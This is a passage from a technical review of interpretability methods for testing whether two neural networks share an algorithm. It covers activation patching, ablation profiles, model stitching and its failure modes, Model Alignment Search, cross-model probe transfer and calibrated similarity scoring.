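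| Llama, number properties | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | no effect |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | moved the wrong way |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | no effect |
| Mistral, dates | all five | 0.98 | −0.006 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | control moved the answers as much |
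| Mistral, comparison | all five | 0.83 | +0.088 | control moved the answers as much |

The patches failed in three ways. Some changed the answers, but so did the controls. One made the source's answer less likely, and the rest had almost no effect. If patching matched heads has almost no effect in either network, the profiles will agree only because both are near zero, which isn't evidence that the heads do the same job.

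Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, though these include every model and every family. Most of the head-transfer results are single estimates without confidence intervals. Each family's 25 questions also share fixed templates, so they count as fewer than 25 independent questions.

### Whether the transfer test could have succeeded

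Negative results are informative only if the test can detect a portable operation when one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls, which gave mixed results.

One experiment used a function vector, an average direction computed from worked examples of a task. Adding it to a network's activations can make the network do that task. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify a task. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. The head-transfer experiments resemble this harder case, because the target question already specifies an operation that the patch has to override.

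The other control used small transformers trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10, in which only the last digit counts. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact form that a swap could override. In that network, the swap raised the rate of answers for the inserted operation from 4% to 94%. The most effective random change of the same size reached 33%, so a 30% success rate for the swap would have been weak evidence. The other two networks neither support nor undermine the test. The control also differed from the main study in that it intervened on the residual stream rather than on attention heads.

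The failures in the large models therefore do not show that the heads carry no operation. Quirke makes the same point and limits the conclusion to the interventions tested. The study does show that necessity, decodability and repair can all be present without a detectable transfer.

Quirke also looked for a portable operation in Qwen on two-step problems of the form (a ± b) × c. The activations clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in the brackets, but adding the direction that separated them produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials in either direction (95% upper bound on the success rate: 10.9%). Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. For the multiplication problems, the intervention barely changed the output in one of the two directions, so the result in that direction is weaker evidence. A matching experiment in Llama failed before the intervention.

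A researcher comparing two networks needs a positive control in both. Otherwise, a patch may work in the first network and fail in the second because the test works less well there, even if both networks use the operation in the same way. The control should involve the same kind of part and prompt as the probe.

### Profiles within one model family

Before these studies, Tigges and colleagues compared ablation effects across the Pythia family. They tracked indirect object identification over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but they used only 70 questions.

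They began by working out the three-step circuit in the smallest of these models at the end of training. First, some heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads then use this to steer later heads away from that name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Tigges and colleagues measured each step with path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route through the network. They divided the effect of disrupting the heads identified as responsible for a step by the effect of disrupting every head that could have contributed to it. A score of 100% would mean the identified heads account for the whole effect.

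Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly steady in every model. Most were above 50%, and those for the last step were above 70%. Individual heads did change, however. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. A profile of that head alone would show a large change in the middle of training, but a profile that combined all heads with the same function would show very little.

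Combining heads in this way makes agreement easier to find. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that exceeded 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour and whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a head that behaved like a name mover but had no effect on that preference, or weakened it, would not have lowered the score. The smallest model's circuit still lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use, and larger models' circuits tend to have more components, so a one-to-one map would leave some unpaired.

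The same type of head can have opposite effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads reduce the preference for the correct name in GPT-2 Small but increase it in Pythia, where both names are already likely and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Each profile should therefore record the direction of each effect as well as its size.

All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues caution that the agreement may be specific to that family, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

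### Profiles across model families

Xu's three models come from different training pipelines. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE shares much of OLMo's design and training data, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer. All three models assign a higher probability to the right name than to the giver's on at least 99.6% of 500 name-completion prompts. Xu used only names and words that form a single token in every model.

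The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed each group of heads. The figures in brackets are averages for random heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Attend to the giver | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

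Each model depends most on a different group of heads. Pythia's accuracy drops sharply without the heads that attend to the previous token, whereas one of the other two models does slightly better without theirs and the other does considerably better. The ten-sample comparison with random heads did not include this group, so the largest effect in the table has less support than some smaller ones.

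Before the removal, OLMoE's accuracy was only 58.6%, because it often ranked an ordinary word or a punctuation mark above both names. It already ranked the right name above the giver's almost every time, so nearly all of its 26-point gain must come from prompts where the right name overtook something other than the giver's name. The gain therefore had little to do with choosing between the names, which is the part of the task the probe is meant to examine.

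The results from Pythia also seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found name-mover heads important throughout the family. In Xu's experiment, removing heads that attend to the right name slightly improved Pythia's accuracy. The selection rules probably explain much of this difference. Xu selected heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only those whose removal hurt performance. The same model can therefore count as a match or a mismatch, depending on how the heads are chosen.

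Xu also tested number comparison. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. All three models were 99.6% accurate. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the start year. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 0.6 in OLMo and 4.6 in OLMoE. Removing random heads had essentially no effect in any model.

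These heads contribute to OLMo's performance, although its accuracy barely depends on them. The margin between valid and invalid years fell by 1.98 from about 5.0 in OLMo, and by 2.33 from about 4.8 in OLMoE. These two models therefore look much more alike by margin than Pythia and OLMo do by accuracy. The small drops in accuracy may mean that other heads can perform the same function, or that attention to the start year is a poor way to find the heads that matter.

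Xu concludes from four tasks in three models that no two of the twelve task-model combinations depend on the same type of head to a comparable extent. The evidence is strong on name completion but weaker on the other tasks. On the task of recalling where someone lives, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy more than removing any other group in both OLMo and OLMoE. Accuracy fell by 32.0 points from 79.0% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0% in OLMoE. Each model lost about 41% of its initial accuracy, so the two agree more closely than Xu's summary suggests.

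Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads, because these were the most important group for OLMoE on three of the four tasks. This ranking is uncertain for number comparison. Removing eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing the five heads selected for the task (6.0 points versus 4.6), but it reduced the margin slightly less. The proposal is also based on only one mixture-of-experts model.

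Xu had only one trained copy of each model. Two copies of Pythia 1B trained with different random seeds might also depend on different groups of heads, in which case the differences between models would have little to do with architecture or training data.

### Shared features in pairs of vision models

Comparing networks by heads may make them look more different than they are, since the same information can pass through different heads. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compare learned features instead. They extend cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that describe a model's computation through sparse features. Each feature can influence several later layers. Their version, Universal Circuits, learns one set of features for two vision models at once. Training rewards using few features and reproducing the models' outputs.

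For each image class, such as "rabbit", they prune each model's features to a circuit and find the features that appear in both circuits. The two circuits typically share a few hundred features. These shared features alone give 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. This is evidence that the shared features are sufficient, measured against the circuits rather than the whole networks.

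Hundreds of other features are available to both models, but only one model's circuit includes them. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the models weighting the same concepts differently. Two networks can therefore represent the same feature when only one relies on it for a given class, and comparing their representations would miss that difference.

Learning the features jointly avoids matching two separate sets afterwards, but it also biases the method towards features that fit both models. The 89–98% figure would be stronger evidence of a shared computation if pairs that include an untrained model scored much lower. Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared features to transfer an image class from one model to the other without gradient training in the second. That result is harder to explain by saying that the features merely describe both models well, because the second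 model has to use the transferred features.

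## Passing activations from one network into the other

A researcher builds a profile from each network's own activations, but can also pass activations from one network into the other and check whether the second can continue the computation. This seems like a stronger test because the second network has to use what it receives. How much a success proves depends on what the researcher puts between the two networks.

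### Exchanging activations with a fine-tuned copy

When one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, activations may be passed between them without being transformed. Both networks started from the same weights, so a head's output probably still means roughly the same thing in each. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Weight Patching* to study how fine-tuning teaches a language model to follow instructions. They give the base model and the fine-tuned copy the same prompt, then replace one component's activation in the base model with the copy's.

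To score the result, they first run the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction. The average difference in its residual stream gives a direction associated with following the instruction. They then measure *F*, the similarity between a model's residual stream and that direction at one chosen layer and position:

recovery = (*F* after the swap − *F* in the base model) / (*F* in the fine-tuned model − *F* in the base model)

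If *F* is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 after the swap, the component recovers 75% of the difference.

Sun and colleagues calculate the same score after swapping a component's weights instead of its activation, and the two scores can differ. For example, fine-tuning might create a signal in layer 3 that a head in layer 12 only passes on. Copying that head's activation into the base model also copies the signal, so recovery is high. Copying the head's weights recovers little, because the base model's layer 3 never produces the signal. An activation swap alone can therefore attribute the difference between two models to the wrong component.

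If swapping activations on the same prompt leaves the answer unchanged, the part may do the same work in both models, or it may not matter in either. Paired questions are more informative. The researcher can take a head's activation from the fine-tuned model's run on the Louvre prompt, insert it into the base model's run on the Colosseum prompt, and compare the effect with that of inserting the base model's own Louvre activation. If both shift the answer equally far towards "Paris", the base model can use the fine-tuned model's version of the information as effectively as its own, though the two models may have produced that information by different steps.

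Passing activations directly from one network into another becomes unreliable as the networks become less similar. Even between two snapshots from a single training run, the activations can need to be rotated first, as McCann's did.

### How stitching works

Passing activations between separately trained networks requires a layer that translates them. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed one in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it into a general method for comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). The method joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable layer called the stitch.

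1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Run an input through the sender up to a chosen layer.
3. Pass the activations through the stitch and into the receiver's remaining layers.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the combined network gives the right answers.
5. Measure the combined network's error on new inputs.

The stitching penalty is the extra error that results from replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's:

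penalty = min over *s* of *L*(*B*_late ∘ *s* ∘ *A*_early) − *L*(*B*)

*A* is the sender, *B* the receiver, *s* the stitch and *L* the error, and ∘ means applying the function on the right first. A penalty of zero or less means the sender's early layers work at least as well for the receiver as its own early layers.

The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. In image networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map separately to the activations at each position in the image. In transformers it can be a linear map applied to each token separately.

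Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points could be stitched together at every layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Stitching a network trained with labels to one that had learned its representations without labels lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. Early layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects also worked in a network that distinguishes ten classes. Layers from a network trained on more data improved a network trained on less.

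They inferred from results like these that successful networks tend to have essentially the same internal representations, reasoning that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch. To check that the stitch alone did not explain the results, they also tested an untrained sender. The penalty was high, particularly in later layers.

Stitching has an advantage over measures that compare activations directly. If someone appends 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector, a direct measure of similarity changes, whereas a stitch can discard those numbers. But this tolerance also makes a successful stitch weaker evidence that the two networks compute the same function internally, because the stitch may discard anything that doesn't help it produce the right answer.

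In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image networks, trying every combination of layers rather than only corresponding ones. Each sender layer fitted nearly all receiver layers at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only one or two nearby layers. Activations from near the end of one network therefore worked near the start of another.

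Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The networks may preserve much more detail about the image than people usually assume, or the stitch may find activations that the receiver would not normally produce but that still lead to the right answer. They tested the second idea by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's usual ones. The differences were mostly in the predicted direction, but they were too small and inconsistent to be conclusive.

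### Colour patches in a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on networks they knew relied on different information. They made several coloured versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit always has its own background colour, so either the colour or the shape identifies it. They controlled which cue a network relied on by training some networks on images with random colours, where only the shape is useful, and others on images where only the colour is useful.

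In one experiment, the receiver recognised shapes, the sender recognised colours, and the stitch was trained on images where the two cues agree. The combined network was more accurate than the receiver alone at every layer tested. By the usual criterion, the two networks are therefore compatible, even though one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

The colour network might still carry some information about shape that the stitch could extract, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, stitched it into a classifier trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone. Each colour stood for a digit. If red stood for 0, for example, the receiver's correct output for a red patch was "0". The combined network was 100% accurate at all five stitching points, compared with the digit classifier's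 own accuracy of 99.0%.

The result shows that activations containing no information about any digit's shape can still make the late layers of a digit classifier give all ten answers. The extra percentage point does not mean that colour patches give a better representation of digits. The patches behind the 100% come in ten distinct colours, which are much easier to tell apart than the handwritten digits behind the 99.0%.

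The stitch can work even without a sender network. Smith and colleagues chose ten random points in the receiver's activation space, one for each class, and generated thousands of noisy copies of each. The stitch passed these clusters into a digit classifier with full success. They then tried larger networks, including classifiers of birdsong and of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one run of each experiment.

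| Sender → receiver | Stitched before the first block | Stitched before the third block | Stitched before the final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in 1,000 clusters → photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Photographs (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Photographs → photographs with altered textures | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Photographs with altered textures → photographs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

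Stitching does not always succeed. Early layers are harder to stitch in these networks, and the sender in the last row never reaches the baseline. But a failure is hard to interpret, because a better stitch may exist that training did not find.

Perhaps the most revealing experiment used the same network as sender and receiver. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together, but trained the stitch with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 should produce the answer "8". When the cut was in the later layers, the stitched network gave the shifted answers about as accurately as the original network had recognised digits. The original network's activations for a 7 and an 8 must differ for it to tell the digits apart, yet the stitch could substitute one for the other.

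### One usable input per class

Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeed largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. Suppose the centres of ten clusters are **c**₁ to **c**₁₀. For each class, pick any activation that makes the receiver give the right answer, and call these **t**₁ to **t**₁₀. If none of the centres is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix *W* such that

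*W***c**ᵢ = **t**ᵢ for every class *i*

Ten random points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always meet this condition. The stitch therefore needs only one input per class that the receiver's late layers can classify correctly. This holds whether the clusters come from colours, photographs or random numbers. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted than a general matrix, which may be one reason noise was harder to stitch into early layers.

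When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider, accuracy in one digit classifier fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop is small, but the explanation predicts it.

Nonlinear maps can match an algorithm to almost any network because they are so powerful, which makes the match misleading. In stitching, even a linear layer is powerful enough to mislead, and restricting it further doesn't solve the problem. With a mild penalty on the size of the layer's weights, the colour network still stitched into the digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. Heavier penalties made many of these stitches fail, but they also made stitches from a network to itself fail.

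An untrained sender is a better control, and it would have exposed the problem in the colour-patch experiment. When Smith and colleagues replaced the trained sender with an untrained one, accuracy was still 100% at every layer, because ten flat colours stay easy to separate even after passing through random weights. The control may not expose the shifted labels, though. Handwritten digits become harder to separate in the later layers of an untrained network, where a simple classifier's accuracy falls to about 83%. A trained sender would therefore probably do better than an untrained one, even though the stitch would still match the wrong digits.

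Stitching accuracy can't rank representations either. On images where colour and shape agree, passing the colour-patch network's activations into the digit network improved the digit network's accuracy, and passing activations the other way improved the colour-patch network's. Ranking by accuracy would therefore make each representation better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch itself can add accuracy.

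Tasks with few possible answers are most prone to this problem. For example, among the networks that check whether a list contains each number exactly once, a sorting network may already have computed the answer by the layer where we cut it. The stitch then only has to pass on "yes" or "no", and a counting network's late layers could give the right answer without ever receiving a count. The combined network would be accurate even though the two networks use different methods.

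### Invariance-aware stitching

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) agree that ordinary stitching is misleading and propose testing what each network ignores. A network that classifies by colour will treat a red 3 and a red 7 alike, while one that classifies by shape will distinguish them. Ordinary stitching rarely reveals this difference because colour and shape seldom vary independently in real images.

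Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitch on artificial images and test it on real ones. They make each artificial image by starting from random noise and gradually changing the pixels until the sender's activations at the stitching layer are almost the same as for a real photograph. The two images may still look nothing alike.

The new method trains the combined network to reproduce what the receiver itself does with the artificial image, whereas ordinary stitching usually trains it to give the correct label. Different versions of the method match the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at the stitching layer, or its activations at every layer from there to the second-to-last.

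If the receiver ignores the same things as the sender, it responds to the artificial image much as it does to the real photograph, and the stitch learns a mapping that also works on real images. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, its response to the artificial image is unrelated to its response to the photograph, and the stitch learns a mapping that fails on real images.

This also explains why the repair does not work when the stitch is trained to predict correct labels. The artificial image has the same label as the original photograph and produces nearly the same activations in the sender, so the stitch receives almost the same training as before.

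Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

- the receiver itself
- a copy trained from a different random start
- a network that had learned its representations without labels
- a network trained on images in which a single coloured pixel gives away the class

The last of these relies almost entirely on the pixel and does little better than chance on ordinary images. Under ordinary stitching, it still agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers, whatever the target. With the artificial images and a target taken from the receiver, agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell less for the other senders, with larger drops for those that differed more from the receiver.

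The method also reduces false success from cues that neither network uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues modified the images used for stitching by adding pixels that revealed the class. Neither network had seen such pixels in training, but ordinary stitches learned to use them, which accounted for part of their success. Training stitches on the artificial images greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

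Some earlier conclusions may therefore need to change. Ordinary stitching had suggested that standard networks are similar to robust ones, which are trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Under the new method, the two kinds differed clearly, and robust networks resembled each other more than standard networks did.

Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. No version of the training target was best for every architecture, and versions that gave higher agreement sometimes relied more on unfamiliar cues. Applying the repair to language models would take further work because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

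Two networks may score low because they ignore different things in strange artificial images, even if they treat every realistic input the same way. The test may therefore be too strict for a researcher who only cares about realistic inputs.

### Model Alignment Search

Stitching replaces the receiver's entire activation at the cut. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) exchanges only part of it and requires the exchange to work in both directions. It learns a separate rotation for each network, along with a scaling factor, so that the information the networks share ends up in the same few entries. The exchange works like the swaps used to test for an algorithm's variable, except that the inserted entries can come from a different network.

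If **h**₁ is the first network's activation and **h**₂ is the second's, the activation inserted into the second network is

**h**₂′ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂**h**₂ + DQ₁**h**₁]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the learned rotations. D keeps the shared entries and sets the others to zero, while I − D does the opposite. The formula rotates both activations, replaces the second network's shared entries with the first's, and rotates the result back. If the networks have different widths, D also adds zeros or drops entries to make them fit.

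Suppose each network's rotated activation has two entries, and the first entry is the number of objects the network has counted. The rotated activation is (3, −0.8) in the first network and (5, 0.3) in the second. The exchange replaces only the 5 in the second network with the 3 from the first, giving (3, 0.3). The second network should then continue as if it had counted three objects.

Grant trains the rotations on exchanges from the first network to the second, from the second to the first, and within each network. The exchanges within a network encourage the shared entries to contain only information that the network itself uses. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new examples in the direction that does worst.

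Stitching is a more lenient test on both counts. Grant notes that a stitch can use parts of the sender's activation that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour, and that it needs to produce only one adequate activation for each outcome. In recurrent networks trained to count, a stitch worked almost perfectly even when it could pass on only two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four.

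The counting task presents 1 to 20 objects as a sequence of tokens, followed by a signal. The network must then produce one response token per object and stop. Grant trained each network to more than 99.99% accuracy, and a test run counted as correct only if the network got every predictable token right.

Recurrent networks read the sequence one token at a time and update a running state. Exchanging hidden states worked between two recurrent networks trained from different random starts, but mostly failed between a recurrent network and a small transformer, even though both of these networks count almost perfectly. Earlier research suggests this is because the transformer recounts from the sequence at each step, whereas the recurrent network stores a running count. Inserting a count into one of the transformer's hidden states therefore has little lasting effect.

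A transfer probe should detect this kind of difference. Two standard measures that compare activation patterns missed it and suggested more similarity than the exchanges supported. The failed exchange would be weaker evidence on its own, since a poor pair of rotations could also cause it, but here the earlier research provides independent support.

Grant also compared networks trained on different tasks. Some had to respond with the number of objects rounded to the nearest multiple of three, and others with the remainder after dividing that number by four. Grant could use swaps to locate a single variable for the number within each kind of network, but exchanging that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Two networks can therefore both represent a number even when neither can fully use the other's representation.

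Grant's test on language models gave a less clear result. It used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be either toxic or non-toxic. Toxic models exchanged activations more successfully with each other than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models did about as well with toxic models as with each other.

Grant acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee that the exchanged entries contain only relevant information. The method also needs the same untrained-network control as other learned maps, because it trains the rotations on successful exchanges.

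A two-way exchange is also weak evidence of how each network arrived at the information. For example, one network might recognise digits by colour and another by shape. On images where the two cues agree, both may represent "seven" in a late layer, and they could plausibly exchange it in both directions. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to exchange activations at earlier layers or use images where the cues conflict.

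### Carrying a linear probe to another model

A researcher can also transfer a linear probe instead of activations, but moving the probe directly doesn't work, even between models of similar size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that probes moved this way between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance.

The paper solves this by describing each example through its relation to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors, usually 300 of them. For each new example, the method joins the activations from all layers into one long list, **u**, and calculates its angle to the corresponding list for each anchor, **v**:

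angle = arccos(**u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖))

This produces 300 angles, one per anchor, whatever the model's size. If a question is close to anchor 12 and far from anchor 40 in one model, the same may well be true in another, even though the underlying activations look unrelated. The method needs no labelled examples from the second model and trains nothing on it.

In each of the paper's settings, which covered trivia, safety monitoring and mathematics, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the second model. A probe trained on a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 94.8 on one with 70 billion, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

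A failed transfer does not show that the information is missing. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 52.4 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to the 50 expected from guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 78.5, so the information was readable there.

Success leaves open how a model computed the information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves a result about the final layer that makes this clear. Suppose two models of the same width give identical output scores for every input. Each calculates its scores by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix, so

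U₁**h**₁ = U₂**h**₂

If both matrices have full rank, meaning no direction in the final activation is lost, we can undo U₂ and write **h**₂ as a fixed linear function of **h**₁. If the activations also vary in every direction, that function is reversible. Any linear probe on one model's final layer then has an exact equivalent on the other's.

This proof doesn't involve the earlier layers. One model could sort a list while the other counted its entries, and their final-layer probes would still transfer perfectly as long as the conditions held. Real models never agree exactly, but the paper also proves an approximate version of the result. So when two models produce similar outputs, successful transfer at the final layer adds little evidence that they compute those outputs in the same way. Transfer from earlier layers is more informative, because identical outputs don't guarantee it.

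A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but a probe trained on its activations could predict the correct option well. Either the model held information about the right answers that it often didn't use, or the probe relied on patterns in the wording of the questions. In both cases, we can't tell from the probe's accuracy what produced the model's answers.

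Conversely, two models could agree on every probe and still differ in a direction that one of them depends on, because probes miss any information in directions they do not read. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows that two models are guaranteed to share only the part of their activations that the chosen probes can detect.

To test whether the second model uses the information, the researcher has to alter the activation along the direction the transferred probe reads and see whether the answer changes accordingly, with the same controls as for any other patch. Quirke's two-step arithmetic problems show why this test is necessary, because the operation was readable but could not be switched in this way.

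## Scoring the match against pairs known to be the same or different

The interventions produce a profile for each network, which is a list of their effects. A simple way to score the match is to correlate the two lists. The correlation is high if the interventions that change the answer most in the first network also change it most in the second. But a correlation of 0.55, for example, could be a good match or a poor one, because networks that use different methods can still have similar profiles. Damage to the first layer disrupts almost any network, and a confusing question is often hard for both.

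McCann's correlations between bracket-checking networks range from 0.52 to 0.69, but we can't tell whether 0.6 is low without scores for networks that check brackets by different methods.

### A baseline from shuffling

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that researchers need a baseline to interpret a similarity score. They found that common measures for comparing activations give positive scores even to unrelated random numbers. These scores grow with the width of the networks relative to the number of inputs. They also grow with depth if the researcher compares every pair of layers and reports the highest score, because more comparisons produce a higher maximum by chance.

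Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one input line up with the other network's activations for a different input. They recalculate the score for each of 200 shuffles and take τ, a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(*s* − τ) / (*s*_max − τ)

where *s* is the observed score and *s*_max is the highest possible one. Negative values count as zero.

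Calibration can change a conclusion. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, similarity measured with linear CKA, a popular method, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. This suggested that more capable language models represent things more as vision models do, but calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

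Researchers can apply the same method to a transfer probe by shuffling how interventions in one network are paired with interventions in the other. If the researcher chose the best of several layers or maps, that selection has to be repeated for every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues also warn that grouped data need restricted shuffles, and questions that share a template are grouped data.

Beating this baseline shows only that the profiles are related. A network that sorts a list and one that counts its duplicates would probably beat it too, since both have to respond to repeated numbers. To tell such networks apart, we need reference pairs whose methods are already known.

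### Rescaling between two reference values

Suppose the researcher has some pairs of networks built to share an algorithm and others built to do the same task by different algorithms. If *s*_same and *s*_diff are the average scores of these two groups, the rescaled score is

(*s* − *s*_diff) / (*s*_same − *s*_diff)

A value of 0 means the pair under test scores like a typical pair with different algorithms, and a value of 1 means it scores like a typical pair with the same algorithm. If the raw score is 0.55 and the reference values are 0.40 and 0.60, the result is (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.75. This is the raw score's position between the two reference values, not the probability that the networks share an algorithm or the fraction of steps they have in common.

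Raw scores can also make a match look better than it is. A correlation of 0.90 rescales to only 0.2 if pairs known to be different score 0.88 and pairs known to be the same score 0.98.

The rescaled score is sensitive to errors in the reference values. If each reference value in the first example could be off by 0.05, the rescaled score could be between 0.5 and 1. When the two reference values are nearly equal, the probe cannot separate the algorithms and the rescaled score is meaningless. The researcher should therefore report the spread of scores among the reference pairs as well as the averages. If the two groups overlap heavily, the researcher can't tell from a single pair's score which group the pair belongs to.

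### Choosing the reference pairs

Both networks in a reference pair must be able to do the task. An untrained network is useful for testing the alignment map, but its score can't be used for *s*_diff because it has no algorithm for the task.

Copies of a network trained from different random seeds may not share an algorithm, so they are unreliable as pairs known to be the same. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained had nearly the same accuracy but differed in whether they relied on a shortcut. It is safer to build networks from a known procedure, or to control what they can learn, as Smith and colleagues did when they trained some digit classifiers on shape and others on colour.

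Later research can also change which pairs count as different. A researcher might have used a clock and a pizza network to set *s*_diff, but *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that such networks all converge on one algorithm. If that is right, the pair belongs with the pairs known to be the same.

Reference pairs can also show that a measure is unreliable. Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations predict recorded brain activity. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this practice in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with artificial networks of known design and checking whether a candidate with the same design scored highest.

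The right design often scored highest, but not always. With linear regression, a wrong design scored highest for several layers. For example, the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was a recurrent network. With CKA, the right design scored highest for every network tested, though some wrong designs came close.

Han and colleagues summarise how well a measure separates designs by dividing the difference between the matching score and the average non-matching score by their sum. For the reference values 0.60 and 0.40, this index is 0.2. They found that the index depended on the images as well as the networks.

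No measure is reliable enough to use without checking it against reference pairs. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, evaluates 24 of them on graph, language and vision data. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses this benchmark, observes that the measures' performance depends heavily on the task. Reference pairs should therefore do the same task as the networks under test and be compared using the same questions, interventions and kind of map.

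### Showing a match within a margin

If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the score of the pair under test and the scores of pairs that share an algorithm, the data may just be too noisy to reveal one. To show equivalence, the researcher has to choose a margin beforehand, the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. For a rescaled score, usually only the lower side matters, because scoring above the typical matching pair is not evidence of a mismatch.

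The table shows three possible results for a researcher who requires a rescaled score above 0.8.

| Rescaled score | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 to 1.05 | undecided: no clear difference from matching pairs, but no match within the margin either |
| 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.94 | slightly below matching pairs, but within the margin |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | too low to count as a match |

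The interval must include the uncertainty in the reference values. One way to do this is to resample the reference pairs along with the questions.

A study can be too small to show equivalence even if the networks are identical in the relevant respect. Knopov and Shvai (2026) give an example in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Two ways of training an image model scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01. With two training runs per method, the test returned a p-value of 0.33, far too high to establish equivalence. Given the variation between runs, a study of that size had only about a 3% chance of establishing it. Even if the methods were equal, an 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method.

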